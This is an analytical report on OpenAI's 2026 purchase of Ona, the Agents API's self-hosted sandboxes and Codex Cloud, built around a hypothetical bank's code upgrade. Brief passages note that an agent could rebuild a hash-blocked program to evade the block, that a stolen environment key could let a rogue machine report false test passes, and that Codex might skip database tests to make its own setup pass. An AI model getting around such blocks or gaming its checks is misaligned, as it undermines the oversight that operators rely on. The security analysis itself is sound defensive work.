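Some coding agent runs outside OpenAI last several hours. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), coding agents carried out research projects and wrote papers about them. Codex took 6.8 hours on average and Claude Code took 13 hours, with some Claude Code runs lasting more than 40 hours. Experiments took up 67% to 83% of the time, so for much of each run the agent depended more on a computer that stayed on than on the model.

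Outside studies therefore support the claim about hours, at least for demanding research jobs. The claim that Codex works for days on a single task in ordinary use rests only on OpenAI's assertion. None of these studies measured that or examined which work is "most valuable".

Still, a task can last for days without keeping the agent busy for days. *TraceLab* found that the longest 1% of sessions stayed open for about 206 hours or more, and that 92.3% of the time across all sessions was spent waiting for the human. The bank's upgrade would be similar, with a few hours of editing, a night of tests and long waits for two teams to reply. The bank therefore needs an environment that persists through those waits.

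## The deal from agreement in June to closing in August 2026

OpenAI bought a company that already sold cloud environments for agents rather than building them itself. The deal closed sixty days after it was announced. During those sixty days, Anthropic moved to cut off Ona's access to Claude, the models Ona's own agent used, and Ona began switching customers to OpenAI's models.

### Terms and approvals

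Neither company disclosed the price. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI Acquires Ona to Make Codex Safer for Enterprise Developers*, wrote that the deal "appears to be a small acquisition" but gave no figure. OpenAI's earlier purchases are little help in estimating the price because they varied so widely. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI bought the health technology company Torch for around $60 million in January 2026 and io, a device design start-up, for over $6 billion in May 2025.

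Ona had a small staff. Autobound (2026), which collects company news for salespeople, lists 79 employees, and Particle.news' *OpenAI Acquires Ona to Bring Secure Cloud Execution to Codex* gives roughly 80. Particle.news attributes its number to OpenAI, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include one.

The two companies agreed to stay separate until the deal closed, after which Ona's staff would join the Codex team. Neither named the regulators whose approval they needed, but one was in Australia. MLex's *OpenAI-Ona deal sparks regulatory review in Australia* (2026) reported on 29 June that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) was reviewing OpenAI's proposal to buy all the shares of Gitpod, Inc., which traded as Ona. The ACCC asked for comments by 3 July.

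The ACCC noted that OpenAI supplies a software engineering agent and that Ona supplies a platform on which companies run such agents. A regulator might ask whether OpenAI would make the platform worse for rival agents, though it isn't known whether the ACCC asked this. The ACCC also examined OpenAI's bid for a British company, as MLex's *OpenAI's bid for Tomoro AI under review by Australian competition watchdog* reported, so its review of the Ona deal was not a sign of special concern. Since January 2026, Australian law has stopped companies from completing a purchase they have notified to the ACCC until it approves, so the closing on 10 August suggests that the ACCC had no objection.

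No German approval of the deal is publicly known, although Ona began in Kiel. The deal may not have needed one. Germany's competition authority reviews only purchases above certain turnover or price thresholds, and a company with about 80 employees could easily fall below the turnover thresholds.

### What OpenAI and Landgraf said

OpenAI wanted Codex to keep working on a job after the user leaves, and more companies to trust it with the systems their business runs on. OpenAI said a user should be able to start a job on one device, then check its progress, make decisions and review the result from anywhere. It expected the work to include running tests, fixing security flaws and modernising old applications, which is similar to the bank's upgrade.

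Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, said that Ona would make Codex "easier to deploy securely across production workflows", as Curry reported. "Production" here means the software a business uses in its work, rather than a trial. OpenAI also said that it and Ona already shared several customers. Some may have been running Codex on Ona's machines before the announcement, but OpenAI did not say so.

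Johannes Landgraf, Ona's chief executive, wrote that three months earlier he had not been thinking of selling. Conversations with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sottiaux and with the Codex team changed his mind. He argued that Ona had the environments, while OpenAI had the models, a more polished product and users Ona "could never reach alone". His point about users is plausible, since Ona counted 2 million developers over its whole history and more than twice as many people used Codex in a single week.

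Landgraf's other reason was that he agreed with OpenAI's aims. Ona's announcement credits OpenAI with choosing "empowerment and opportunity over fear and obligation". Landgraf did not say whom he was criticizing, but the most likely target is Anthropic, which often talks about the dangers of AI.

He also wanted to reach people who aren't programmers. He thought that at most 1% of the software the world needs exists, and that people who understand their own customers and work, but would never open a terminal, will create much of the rest. He gave thin evidence that Ona suited them, citing an unnamed customer who said it could also make diagrams and presentations.

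### The five controls

OpenAI said that companies need control over five things. For the bank that wants to upgrade its payment service, they might mean the following:

- Where agents run: the nine hours of tests run on a machine in the bank's own cloud account, on the same private network as the test database.
- What agents can access: the agent can use the package store and the test database, but it can't open real customers' payment records.
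- How credentials are limited: the agent's password works only for the test database and expires when the job ends.
- How activity is logged: if the upgraded service later charges someone twice, the bank can find out which commands the agent ran and who authorised them.
- How work is reviewed: the database team sees the proposed change to the table before Codex applies it, and a colleague checks the pull request.

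Codex's cloud service already handled review reasonably well, because each task ended in a list of changed lines that a person could inspect. But every task ran on OpenAI's machines, so customers could not choose to run them elsewhere. Ona sold something for each of the five areas, including these two.

Ona's access controls, for example, let administrators block particular programs. According to SiliconANGLE, the software computes a hash, a short code derived from a program's contents, for each forbidden program. Renaming or moving the program doesn't change its hash, so Ona still blocks it. This is better than a list of forbidden names, but changing even one byte of the program changes the hash, so an agent that can build its own copy from source code may get around the block.

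OpenAI said customers should have these controls, but did not say when it would deliver them through Codex, what they would cost, or which plans would include them. It also said it would keep providing the "intelligence and orchestration", meaning the model and the software that directs the agent's work.

### How many people used Codex

OpenAI said that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, "up 400% from earlier this year". That is a fivefold increase, from about 1 million. Quartz reports 3 million weekly users in April, and Curry reports 4 million in mid-May.

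Those numbers are consistent, but two other growth figures are harder to reconcile. Quartz reported that weekly users had grown more than sixfold since the desktop app came out in February, which implies a starting point of roughly 800,000. OpenAI's "400%" figure implies a higher starting point, 1 million. Unless Codex lost users early in the year, OpenAI was probably counting from a date after the app's release, not from January.

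Curry also repeats a claim from the technology news site The Information that usage was growing by 5% a day. If weekly users had kept growing at that rate, they would have risen from 4 million in mid-May to about 15 million by 11 June. Growth from 4 million to 5 million over the same period is around 1% a day. The 5% may describe a few unusual days or some other measure, such as the amount of text the models processed.

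About one in five Codex users, or about 1 million people, were knowledge workers, OpenAI's term for people such as salespeople and investment bankers who use Codex for work other than programming. Their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. OpenAI had been adding plugins for them, including some for sales and investment banking.

The user figures show that Codex was growing very fast, but they are a poor measure of demand for what Ona sold, because they count someone who asks Codex one question a week the same as an engineer who runs five agents all day. Most of the 5 million users will never need a virtual machine inside a company's private network, and the few customers who do need one are large.

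### Why OpenAI bought Ona

OpenAI may have had several motives for the acquisition. Its stated motive was to fill a technical gap, and the bank's upgrade illustrates that the gap was real.

OpenAI lacked a tested way to create, update and delete hundreds of machines inside other companies' cloud accounts, and Ona had spent years on that problem. Wanting Codex to run overnight does not explain why OpenAI needed Ona, because OpenAI's own containers already did that. OpenAI could also have made them last through a two-day wait by saving their disks for longer.

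Regulated companies need this more than most customers do, which gives the deal a commercial reason as well as a technical one. Nemitz (2026), in *OpenAI brings German startup Ona onto the Codex team*, points to banks, drug companies and public bodies, which must be able to show what an AI system did and keep it under control. Ona said it already had customers of this kind. The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Ona to run Codex agents inside the customer’s own cloud* calls trust the real prize in a race with Anthropic for business customers. Curry thought Anthropic was ahead in selling to businesses.

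This is the best-supported explanation because it accounts for the choice of Ona in particular. It also fits OpenAI's announcement, in which the company wrote more about control and security than about keeping a task running. The main weakness is that neither company published sales figures, so outsiders can't tell how many banks had turned Codex down because of where it ran, or how much Ona's customers were paying.

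Hiring Ona's team was probably also part of OpenAI's motive, but it doesn't fully explain the deal. OpenAI said from the start that the team would join the Codex team, and engineers who have run other companies' programming environments for years are hard to find. If OpenAI had wanted only the people, however, it could have hired them and shut down the product. It did something close to that in September 2025 with the team behind Alex, a coding assistant for Apple's programming tool Xcode. Alex stopped accepting new downloads within weeks. With Ona, OpenAI bought all the shares, singled out the technology in its announcement and kept the product running after the closing.

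The remaining explanation is that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. 杨, in *OpenAI收购云环境初创公司Ona，强化AI编程助手Codex竞争力*, reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed a prospectus with the American securities regulator on Monday of the same week, 8 June. A confidential filing lets a company get the regulator's comments before investors see the document. *OpenAI compra Ona* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a commentary on a small Spanish site, treats this timing as the part of the story that OpenAI left out. Curry also thought a better product for businesses could help OpenAI's share sale.

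The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI's planned listing motivated the acquisition. According to Landgraf, the talks took place in the spring, when OpenAI was presumably already preparing its filing, so the two would have overlapped whether or not one caused the other. OpenAI had also been buying companies regularly for more than a year. Curry reports that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion, and a company with about 80 employees would hardly change OpenAI's accounts. Ona could still have helped OpenAI tell investors that large companies would trust Codex, but that argument depends on those companies buying Codex, so the listing at most made the commercial motive somewhat more urgent.

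### OpenAI's other purchases for developers

Ona was at least the third developer-tools company that OpenAI agreed to buy in 2026. In March, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose tools find and fix security weaknesses in AI applications. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI wanted the tools for Frontier, its platform for companies to build their own agents. According to gentic.news, a site whose articles appear to be machine-written, the purchase of Astral also dates to March. Astral makes uv, which installs Python packages, and Ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes.

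OpenAI bid for Tomoro AI between the Promptfoo and Ona deals, so SiliconANGLE is wrong to call Promptfoo its last acquisition before Ona. Some of the dates in 杨's article are also wrong. It puts the purchase of Software Applications, which made an AI interface for Mac computers, in October 2024 and the io deal in May 2026. 财联社's *瞄准AI代理赛道 OpenAI收购云端平台强化Codex竞争力* (2026) gives October 2025 and May 2025, and Quartz also gives May 2025 for io.

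The developer purchases cover different parts of an agent's work. When Codex upgrades a Python service, it may use uv to install the new packages and Ruff to check the edited files. Promptfoo's tools could test whether a malicious document can trick an agent that the company has built. Ona provides the machine on which the work happens. OpenAI was evidently buying the tools around its models as well as improving the models. But it has not published a plan that connects these companies, and it may have bought each one when the chance came up.

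Owning the tools also gives OpenAI some power over competitors. Anthropic's agents install Python packages too, and many of Ona's customers were using Claude.

### The worry about being tied to OpenAI

The day after the announcement, TIC's en la Web objected that OpenAI was selling "control in your cloud" but needed to tie customers to Codex. The unnamed author thought the deal was especially uncomfortable for small businesses and agencies already paying for ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot.

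The objection applies to the bank. Suppose it moves all 60 of its upgrades to Codex. It owns the machines and can switch them off, but its saved jobs, permissions and staff training would be set up for OpenAI's agent, and it would have to redo much of that work to change supplier. If OpenAI then raised its prices, the bank might decide that paying is cheaper than switching.

The first real loss of choice came from Anthropic. In an undated notice from before the closing, Ona told customers that Anthropic intended to end its access to Claude "sometime this week" because of the planned sale to OpenAI. Ona didn't want customers' work to depend on an uncertain deadline, so it acted at once. The effect on customers depended on how they had been using Claude:

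| How the customer used Claude | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ona's own agent on Ona Cloud, with Ona supplying the model | Ona withdrew it immediately and moved existing automations to the closest OpenAI model |
| Ona's own agent, with the company's own Anthropic key | It kept working, but Ona doubted that this would last and strongly recommended moving to Codex |
| Claude Code inside an Ona environment | Ona said customers could still do this |

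Ona told customers with automations that they didn't need to do anything, and it was right that the jobs would keep running. But suppose the shop's owner had spent weeks adjusting the instructions for replacing the payment library until Claude followed them correctly. A different model may interpret the same instructions differently, and it would do so in 60 repositories. A careful owner would test the job on two or three of them before running it on the rest.

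Ona did not explain in its notice what would happen to companies that reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's model services instead of with a key from Anthropic.

OpenAI and Ona had good reason to expect this, because Anthropic had done much the same in June 2025. It cut the code editor Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company, a purchase that later fell through. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

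OpenAI has since acted similarly. After SpaceX bought Cursor, another code editor with a built-in agent, OpenAI decided to cancel Cursor's contract and not to supply it with future models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives a different reason from Kaplan's, that other Elon Musk companies, now part of SpaceX, had broken OpenAI's terms. OpenAI delayed the cancellation for as long as the contract allowed, so Cursor's users had more warning than Ona's. In either case, customers can lose access to a model when the tool they use changes owner.

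Ona responded to the worry by saying its commitment to choice would not change. It pointed out that customers could run several agents in its environments, and that Codex's harness is open source, runs anywhere and supports models from more than one company. It added that the best tools should win on quality, without locking in customers or excluding competitors.

This is a good answer for the harness, because if OpenAI made it worse, a company could keep using an older version or change the code itself. The setup files are fairly portable too, since other suppliers' tools can read `devcontainer.json`. But open-source code does not restore Claude for customers who relied on Ona to supply it. It also does not help a company whose environments depend on Ona's management plane, because OpenAI now owns Ona.

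Before the deal, customers who used Ona's own agent already depended on Anthropic, which could have raised prices or withdrawn a model at any time. In the deal, customers lost a supplier that had no model of its own to sell and so stood to gain by supporting whichever model they preferred. OpenAI earns more when they choose its models.

Large companies with their own keys and cloud accounts were the customers best placed to resist the change. A small team that let Ona choose and supply everything had no say in it. The Spanish author was therefore right to worry about small businesses, even though the immediate harm came from Anthropic.

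### Ona after 10 August

Ona's promise to keep supporting customers "under our existing commitments" covered only the period up to the closing. Landgraf wrote about joining the Codex team and continuing to build after that, and neither company committed to keeping Ona as a separate product.

In October 2026, after the deal had closed, Ona's website had "Part of OpenAI" in its header and still offered links for signing in to the product and contacting sales.

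Small customers, though, got less from Ona than before. Teams on the Core plan that had relied on Ona to supply Claude lost it before the closing, and by November they could not start new Codex sessions from the dashboard either, because Ona had reserved those for the Enterprise plan. They could still use another agent, such as Claude Code, in an Ona environment, but they had to arrange and pay for it themselves. OpenAI has not explained the restriction. It may be meant to keep Ona for large companies while smaller customers use Codex directly, or it may be a temporary step during the move.

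Ona's existing contracts probably remained in force, because a company normally keeps its contracts when another company buys its shares. Some contracts let a customer or supplier leave after a change of owner, as OpenAI's contract with Cursor did. A bank with such a clause could have left Ona in August, but Ona's agreements with its large customers are private.

It is also unclear whether companies with their own Anthropic keys could still use them in Ona's agent after the closing. Ona had expected that access to end, and companies that followed its advice would already have moved to Codex.

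## September 2026: running OpenAI's agents on a customer's own machines

On 10 September 2026, a month after the Ona deal closed, OpenAI released the Agents API in public beta. It lets developers build their own agents on the Codex harness. OpenAI runs the harness, and the developer chooses whether the agent's commands run in a sandbox on OpenAI's machines or in a "self-hosted" one, such as a container in the developer's own cloud account or a sandbox rented from another supplier.

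The bank from the earlier example could use a self-hosted sandbox for its three-day upgrade, because a machine on its private network can reach both the package store and the test database. The bank could also choose the machine's size. OpenAI's largest hosted sandbox has four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory, which may be too little for nine hours of tests.

### Sessions, subagents and the bill

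The unit of work is a session, which OpenAI's *Agents API* defines as a durable instance of an agent that works on tasks and responds to input. OpenAI stores the session's state, so the bank could keep one session going from Monday to Wednesday, adding tasks and correcting the agent while it works.

The harness will probably have to compact a session that long, which means shortening the earlier conversation. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), compaction has run in the background by default since 30 October, so the agent need not wait for it, though it may use more tokens (the short pieces of text in which models read and write). The shortened version can leave out something important. If the security team approved one version of a package on Monday and rejected another, the bank would be wise to have the agent record both decisions in a file instead of relying on the conversation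 to still include them on Wednesday. OpenAI also added an experimental setting that regularly gives the model the current time, which could help an agent that has waited 16 hours for a reply.

An agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, which work in parallel and each keep a separate conversation. In OpenAI's example, a service has started returning errors. One subagent looks at recent deployments, another at the errors, and a third at the software the service depends on, and the main agent combines their findings. Subagents suit research better than editing, because two that change the same file can undo each other's work.

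OpenAI charges no fee for the API, but customers pay for tokens, some tools, and hosted sandboxes if they use them. Since 9 October, OpenAI has billed for hosted sandboxes only while the agent is working. A customer that supplies its own machine pays its cloud provider for it instead, and usually pays for idle time too unless it shuts the machine down.

Tokens can cost much more or less than a customer expects, because the harness resends the conversation to the model at every step. If a job takes 200 steps and the conversation is about 100,000 tokens long, the model receives about 20 million tokens of input. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released on 29 September, costs $2 per million tokens of new input and $0.10 per million tokens of input reused from OpenAI's cache. The job's input would therefore cost about $40 without the cache, or about $2 if nearly all of it came from the cache, plus charges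 for output and for filling the cache.

### How a self-hosted machine connects

The machine needs a program called the executor, which is part of the Codex command-line tool and which the bank starts with the command `codex exec-server`. The executor runs commands and reads and writes files when the harness asks it to. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* sets out the connection, which for the bank would go like this:

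1. An administrator creates an "environment key" in OpenAI's dashboard and sets all its other permissions to "None".
2. The bank's application, using a different key, asks the API to create a session with a self-hosted environment. The API returns an ID for the session, an ID for the environment and an address to connect to.
3. The bank starts a machine on its private network, copies in the payment service's code and installs the Codex command-line tool.
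4. It starts the executor there with the environment ID, the address and the environment key.
5. The executor registers with OpenAI, then opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either side can send a message at any time.
6. OpenAI reports to the bank's application that the environment has connected, and the application sends the task.
7. The harness sends commands over the WebSocket, and the executor returns the results.

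The executor makes all these connections from inside the bank's network, so the bank's firewall has to allow outgoing traffic to two OpenAI addresses but does not have to accept incoming connections. Security teams usually find this much easier to approve. OpenAI's systems can still act inside the network, because their commands arrive over the connection that the executor opened.

The bank's own application can start and shut down these machines, or the bank can use webhooks, which are messages OpenAI sends to a customer's server when a session changes state. E2B, one of the sandbox suppliers, offers a controller that receives these messages and creates a separate sandbox for each session. A bank that wrote its own controller would need a server that OpenAI can reach from the internet, so it would lose some of the advantage of using only outgoing connections.

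On 15 June, OpenAI (2026) changed Codex's public code so that, by default, the executor and the harness encrypt the messages they send over the WebSocket. Each side also checks the other's identity before any commands pass between them. This protects the traffic from anyone who intercepts it, but the harness, which OpenAI runs, has to decrypt it.

### Following one test run

Suppose the agent has edited the payment service and the model generates a request to run the tests. An earlier version of *codex-exec-server*, OpenAI's technical notes for the executor, describes the messages the two sides exchange.

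The harness sends a message with the command, the folder to run it in, and any environment variables it needs. The executor starts the tests on the bank's machine, where they connect to the test database with a password that never has to leave the bank. As the tests print text, the executor sends it to the harness in numbered pieces. When the tests finish, the executor sends an exit code, which is normally zero if every test passed and another number otherwise.

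The loop then continues as it would on a laptop, except that the bank's machine sends the output and any requested files to the harness at OpenAI.

| Item | What is on the bank's machine | What reaches OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service's code | All of it | Files the agent opens and lines that commands print |
| Test database | Nothing, or a temporary copy; the database is elsewhere on the bank's network | Records that appear in test output or in answers to queries |
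| Database password | The password, where the tests can use it | Nothing, unless a command prints it or the agent opens a file containing it |
| Test results | Any reports the tests save | Whatever the tests print |
| Edits | The changed files | The text of the edits, because the model writes it |
| Conversation | Nothing, unless the bank saves a copy | All of it |

Customer-controlled execution therefore keeps most of the bank's data inside the bank, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular piece stays there. If the model starts a test that fails on one payment and prints the whole record, the customer's name and account number go to OpenAI even though the database has not moved, and nobody at the bank has to approve the transfer.

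To limit this, the bank can test with invented payments, or have the tests print only the names of failed tests and save the details in a file. The agent might still open that file to find out what went wrong, so the details should leave out anything the bank can't share. The bank could also block the agent's direct access to the database and give it a small tool that runs a few fixed queries, such as counting payments with no currency. The executor can run this tool on the bank's machine, and only the result goes to the harness.

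Self-hosting still gives the bank an advantage, because it sends OpenAI only what the agent reads. Before work began in a hosted sandbox, the bank would have to give OpenAI all the code the agent might need.

Long test runs may also be vulnerable to dropped connections. In the earlier version, the executor stopped any command it was running if the WebSocket closed. OpenAI now says the executor reconnects after a dropped connection, but doesn't say whether a running command survives. If it doesn't, a network fault overnight could end the bank's tests, as closing the laptop did. The bank should disconnect the network during a short test run and check whether the tests continue before it relies on a nine-hour run. It could also have the agent start the tests through the bank's own job scheduler and collect the results later.

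### What OpenAI keeps

OpenAI does not train models on data from the Agents API unless the customer agrees. It keeps abuse-detection logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it necessary to prevent harm. It keeps sessions until the customer deletes them. A deleted session is no longer available through the API, but OpenAI warns that physically removing the data may take longer.

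The Agents API is not eligible for Zero Data Retention, and OpenAI states that using a self-hosted sandbox does not change this. Under Zero Data Retention, which some customers of its other services can get, OpenAI leaves the content of requests out of its abuse logs and, for eligible services, doesn't store it afterwards. OpenAI also can't guarantee storage for the API in any region except the United States. A German bank could run its machine in Frankfurt but couldn't make OpenAI keep the conversation, including code snippets and test output, in Europe.

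The bank can get stricter terms by running more of the system itself. Codex's harness is open source, and it can call a model through the Responses API, OpenAI's more basic interface. Approved customers can use that interface with Zero Data Retention, and OpenAI offers storage and processing for it in Europe. The bank would then keep the conversation on its own machines, and OpenAI would process each prompt only to answer it, with some exceptions, such as images that OpenAI's filters flag as possible child abuse. But the bank would have to operate the harness, including compaction and recovery after failures, work that OpenAI offers to do in the Agents API.

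Ona's product was closer to this stricter arrangement, since its Amazon runner already kept agent conversations in the customer's account. The Agents API gives a bank less control over these conversations, although the prompts go to a model supplier in both cases.

### Why there are two keys

The bank's application uses a key that lets it create and read sessions and charge model use to the bank. The bank can also give the key permission to manage the vaults in which OpenAI stores credentials for outside tools. A thief with the key could run agents at the bank's expense and read conversations from earlier sessions, so OpenAI tells customers to keep the key out of the sandbox.

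The executor still has to authenticate as the bank's, so it gets the environment key, which can only be used to connect environments. Any program the agent writes or runs can read that key. If a malicious package caused the agent to send the key to an attacker, the attacker could not use it to call a model or read the bank's sessions.

An attacker could still misuse the key. The environment ID is in the sandbox too, so an attacker could take both and try to connect another computer in place of the bank's. If OpenAI accepted it, the harness would send commands to the attacker's computer, which could report that every test had passed. It is not clear whether OpenAI would accept a second machine under the same ID, or whether the newer identity checks would prevent it. OpenAI advises customers to replace or revoke the key when necessary, and since 10 September administrators have been able to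 set a maximum lifetime for new keys. Software from Blaxel, another sandbox supplier, won't start a machine if a customer supplies the same key for both purposes.

Restricting the environment key also doesn't protect the other secrets on the machine. Suppose the bank uses one server for two sessions, one upgrading the payment service and the other updating payroll software. Each session has its own environment ID and executor, but if both executors run under the same user account, the operating system will let either agent open the other's files. The payment agent could read the payroll password, and a prompt injection in one project could expose both. The simplest way to follow OpenAI's advice about separating workloads is to give each session a new machine or container, as Ona's runners do.

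Since 30 October OpenAI has offered some projects an extra check called automatic review, in which a model approves or denies certain requests from the agent based on their risk and what the user asked for. It uses additional tokens. On a customer's own machine, it works only in a container that lets Codex set up its own sandbox, with restricted network access and write permission initially limited to the working folder.

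### What the first customers reported

OpenAI's launch post quotes Jack Weissenberger, the technology chief of Ciridae, who said the company's evaluation score had risen from 0.71 to 0.85 and waiting times had fallen by three quarters. He gave much of the credit to subagents. 鲍's Chinese news report on the launch, *OpenAI推出Agents API公测版，将Codex底层基础设施向开发者开放*, spells the company's name "Cirridae". It also reports that SafetyKit cut the cost of reviewing a case by 60%, and that Hypha reduced failed agent responses by 86% after separating its harness from its sandbox. Nash, a delivery software company, said it ran thousands of agents, some for days.

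None of these companies published its methods, so the numbers are hard to interpret. If Ciridae's score is the share of tasks completed correctly, its agents' failures fell from 29% to 15%, but the score could measure something else. Hypha's 86% drop could be from 7% to 1% or from 0.7% to 0.1%. OpenAI had also released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, a week before the API. If a customer changed its model and its harness at the same time, the model may have caused much of the gain. OpenAI also had no reason to quote customers whose results got worse.

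Hypha's result is the easiest to believe, since Anthropic's trouble with its first, single-container design suggests that it comes from sessions now surviving a failed sandbox. Weissenberger's waiting times are also plausible, because three subagents working at once should finish sooner than one agent doing three jobs in turn. SafetyKit's claimed savings need more explanation, since subagents and longer sessions often use more tokens.

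### Whether this is what OpenAI promised in June

With the Agents API, commands run on the customer's machine and OpenAI runs the model and harness, as OpenAI described in June.

The API delivers less of the control that OpenAI described. The bank can decide where agents run and which systems they can reach, but it has to create the machines, set the network rules and keep its own record of what happened on them. OpenAI keeps a list of each session's messages and tool calls, which helps with an investigation. Ona sold IT departments a finished system with runners, company-wide policies and a read-only role for auditors, but the API is a set of parts for developers and includes nothing like those features.

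Most of the evidence suggests that Ona's engineers did not build the API, despite its similarity to the June plan. According to OpenAI's *codex-exec-server* (2026), a copy of the public code, OpenAI added a first outline of the executor on 19 March 2026, twelve weeks before it announced the deal. The next day it split the code that runs commands into a local and a remote version. In April, OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced a harness and sandboxes for developers who wanted to run agents themselves. By 15 June, when OpenAI added encryption, the executor could already connect outward over a WebSocket, and the two companies were still legally separate.

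OpenAI did not mention Ona when it launched the API. Ona is also not among the nine sandbox partners OpenAI named that day, or the ten suppliers its documentation later had guides for. Its absence from these lists is weak evidence, because OpenAI would be unlikely to list a company it owns as an outside partner.

Ona's staff were due to join the Codex team after 10 August, which left them a month before the launch. They could have helped test the API or write its instructions for customers, and they may have worked on what OpenAI added in October, but no public evidence shows that they did either. OpenAI had designed the central part, the executor and its connection to the harness, before it owned Ona.

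### Whether Codex itself can run in a customer's cloud

Developers can use the Agents API to build something like Codex, but most programmers want the Codex they already have, with its app, saved conversations and pull requests. On the day of the announcement, Coder (2026) asked OpenAI to let companies run all of this on their own machines, as the code editor Cursor already did with its cloud agents. Coder argued that regulated organisations can't send code and secrets to another company's cloud. Coder sells software for running programming workspaces on a company's own infrastructure, so it had an interest in this, but the bank's difficulties in the earlier example support its point.

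As of December 2026, a company's options for running Codex on its own machines depend on which part of Codex it uses. The command-line tool has always been able to run on any suitable machine, including one in the company's cloud account. OpenAI's desktop app can also work on such a machine through SSH, but the company must provide and maintain it.

Ona removes much of that work. In a preview feature, a programmer clicks "Open in ChatGPT" in Ona's dashboard, runs a few commands to set up the SSH connection, and selects the Ona environment in ChatGPT's desktop app. Codex must already be installed and signed in there. Companies on the Enterprise plan can also start Codex from Ona's dashboard and run it on a runner in their own Amazon or Google account. On 23 October, more than two months after the closing, Ona released a fix for Codex conversations that stalled when they resumed after a container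 had recovered, so OpenAI was still maintaining this arrangement for Amazon customers.

In May 2026 OpenAI required users of Codex's own cloud service to keep their code on GitHub's cloud, and told companies that kept it elsewhere to build similar workflows on their own infrastructure with a software toolkit. OpenAI has since changed the service considerably, but it has not publicly offered a setting that sends its tasks to machines in a customer's account. Its partnership with the computer maker Dell, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, may lead to a similar option for companies with their own data centres. OpenAI said that Codex would connect to Dell's system for storing company data, but described most of the rest as things the two companies would explore.

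A bank that wanted to run Codex in its own cloud in December 2026 could do so, most easily by paying for Ona's Enterprise plan. Under that plan, the harness and the commands run in the bank's environment, and only the model runs at OpenAI. This gives the customer more control than OpenAI described in June, when it said it would also provide the orchestration.

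## Codex Cloud after 29 September 2026: work that continues with the laptop closed

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI announced Codex Cloud, a new version of Codex's cloud service, at DevDay, its yearly developer conference. Commands run on OpenAI's machines, so the service suits people who want Codex to keep working after they leave but don't want to supply the machine that a self-hosted sandbox requires.

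The main changes are that OpenAI now saves a task's files for later and that the agent can reach some systems on a company's private network. Agents in the earlier cloud containers could already keep working with the laptop closed, though VeitB wrote on OpenAI's forum the next day, "You can finally close your laptop now and your agents will keep working."

The launch competed for attention with many other announcements. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) mentions more than 20 major ones, and Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026) left Codex Cloud out of the five he thought mattered.

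### Starting on one device and continuing on another

According to CodeReport Global, OpenAI offers Codex Cloud on its Plus, Pro, Business, Healthcare, Education and Enterprise plans, though a company's own settings can limit who gets it. A week after the launch, Tailscale, which makes software for private networks, wrote that OpenAI was still rolling the service out.

To start a task, a programmer opens ChatGPT on the web or in the desktop app, selects "Work in" and then "Cloud", and chooses an environment. She can then turn off her laptop, follow the task from her phone or another computer, and send corrections while it runs. The phone feature that OpenAI previewed in May, by contrast, requires her own computer to stay awake.

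Tasks in Local and Worktree modes still stop when her computer sleeps, so if she expects to leave before a task is done, it is simplest to choose the cloud at the start.

### How Codex prepares an environment

In the earlier service, anyone with an unusual project had to write the setup script by hand. Codex now drafts the setup itself. CodeReport Global, a small site whose guide follows OpenAI's documentation, describes the process:

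1. The user selects the repositories that the environment needs.
2. Codex inspects them to work out which languages, package versions, tools and services the project uses.
3. It prepares a setup and tests it. The user can supply missing access, or ask for a particular version or command.
4. The user reads Codex's report and the files it prepared, and sorts out anything it left unfinished.
5. She saves the environment and publishes it, and new tasks then start from it.

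The setup has two parts. An install script downloads packages and prepares files. A "start skill" contains instructions for starting services, such as a test database, and checking that they are ready. OpenAI probably separates them because the saved disk keeps the packages but not the running programs.

The review in step 4 matters because Codex both wrote the setup and tested it. It could, for example, get a clean result by skipping the tests that need a database, and later tasks might then skip them too. CodeReport Global suggests giving a new environment a small, unimportant job first.

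A user can share a published environment with colleagues, who get the setup but can't edit it or open the user's tasks. They may also get the contents of the prepared files, including any real customer records the setup downloaded as test data.

### What OpenAI saves, and for how long

Each task gets its own workspace, and what it contains later depends on whether the user returns to the same task or starts another:

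| Item | When she returns to the same task | When she starts a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Published setup | The version the task started with | The latest published version |
| Edits she hasn't committed | Still there | Absent |
| Tools the agent installed while working | Still there | Absent, unless she adds them to the setup |
| Conversation | Still there | A new one begins |
| Running programs | May need a restart | The agent starts them from the start skill |

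The first row can cause confusion. Suppose a team moves its environment to a newer version of Node.js, which runs its JavaScript code, and republishes the environment on Wednesday. A task started on Tuesday still has the old version, so the same test can pass in one task and fail in another.

It isn't clear how long OpenAI keeps a task's files and conversation. Neither VeitB's announcement nor CodeReport Global's guide says when they are deleted. The earlier service's 12-hour cache limit is weak evidence of how long the new one keeps saved tasks.

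OpenAI recommends committing important work, which means recording it in the project's version history. But a commit that exists only in the task's workspace would disappear with the workspace, so the programmer also needs to send it to the team's repository, normally by having Codex open a pull request. If a job will wait a week for somebody's approval, she should do this before the wait begins.

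### Package stores, databases and other private systems

Repository access and network access are separate settings. For the network, users can choose a preset that covers package managers or list specific domains, and administrators can set tighter limits for everyone. It is unclear whether the agent is offline by default, as it was in the earlier service, so users may want to check the setting before their first task.

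Allowing the agent to reach a site doesn't log it in. The agent can still read any password the user stores as an environment variable, but Codex Cloud now has network secrets, as Claude Code does. With these, a program gets only a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value in requests to destinations the user has allowed.

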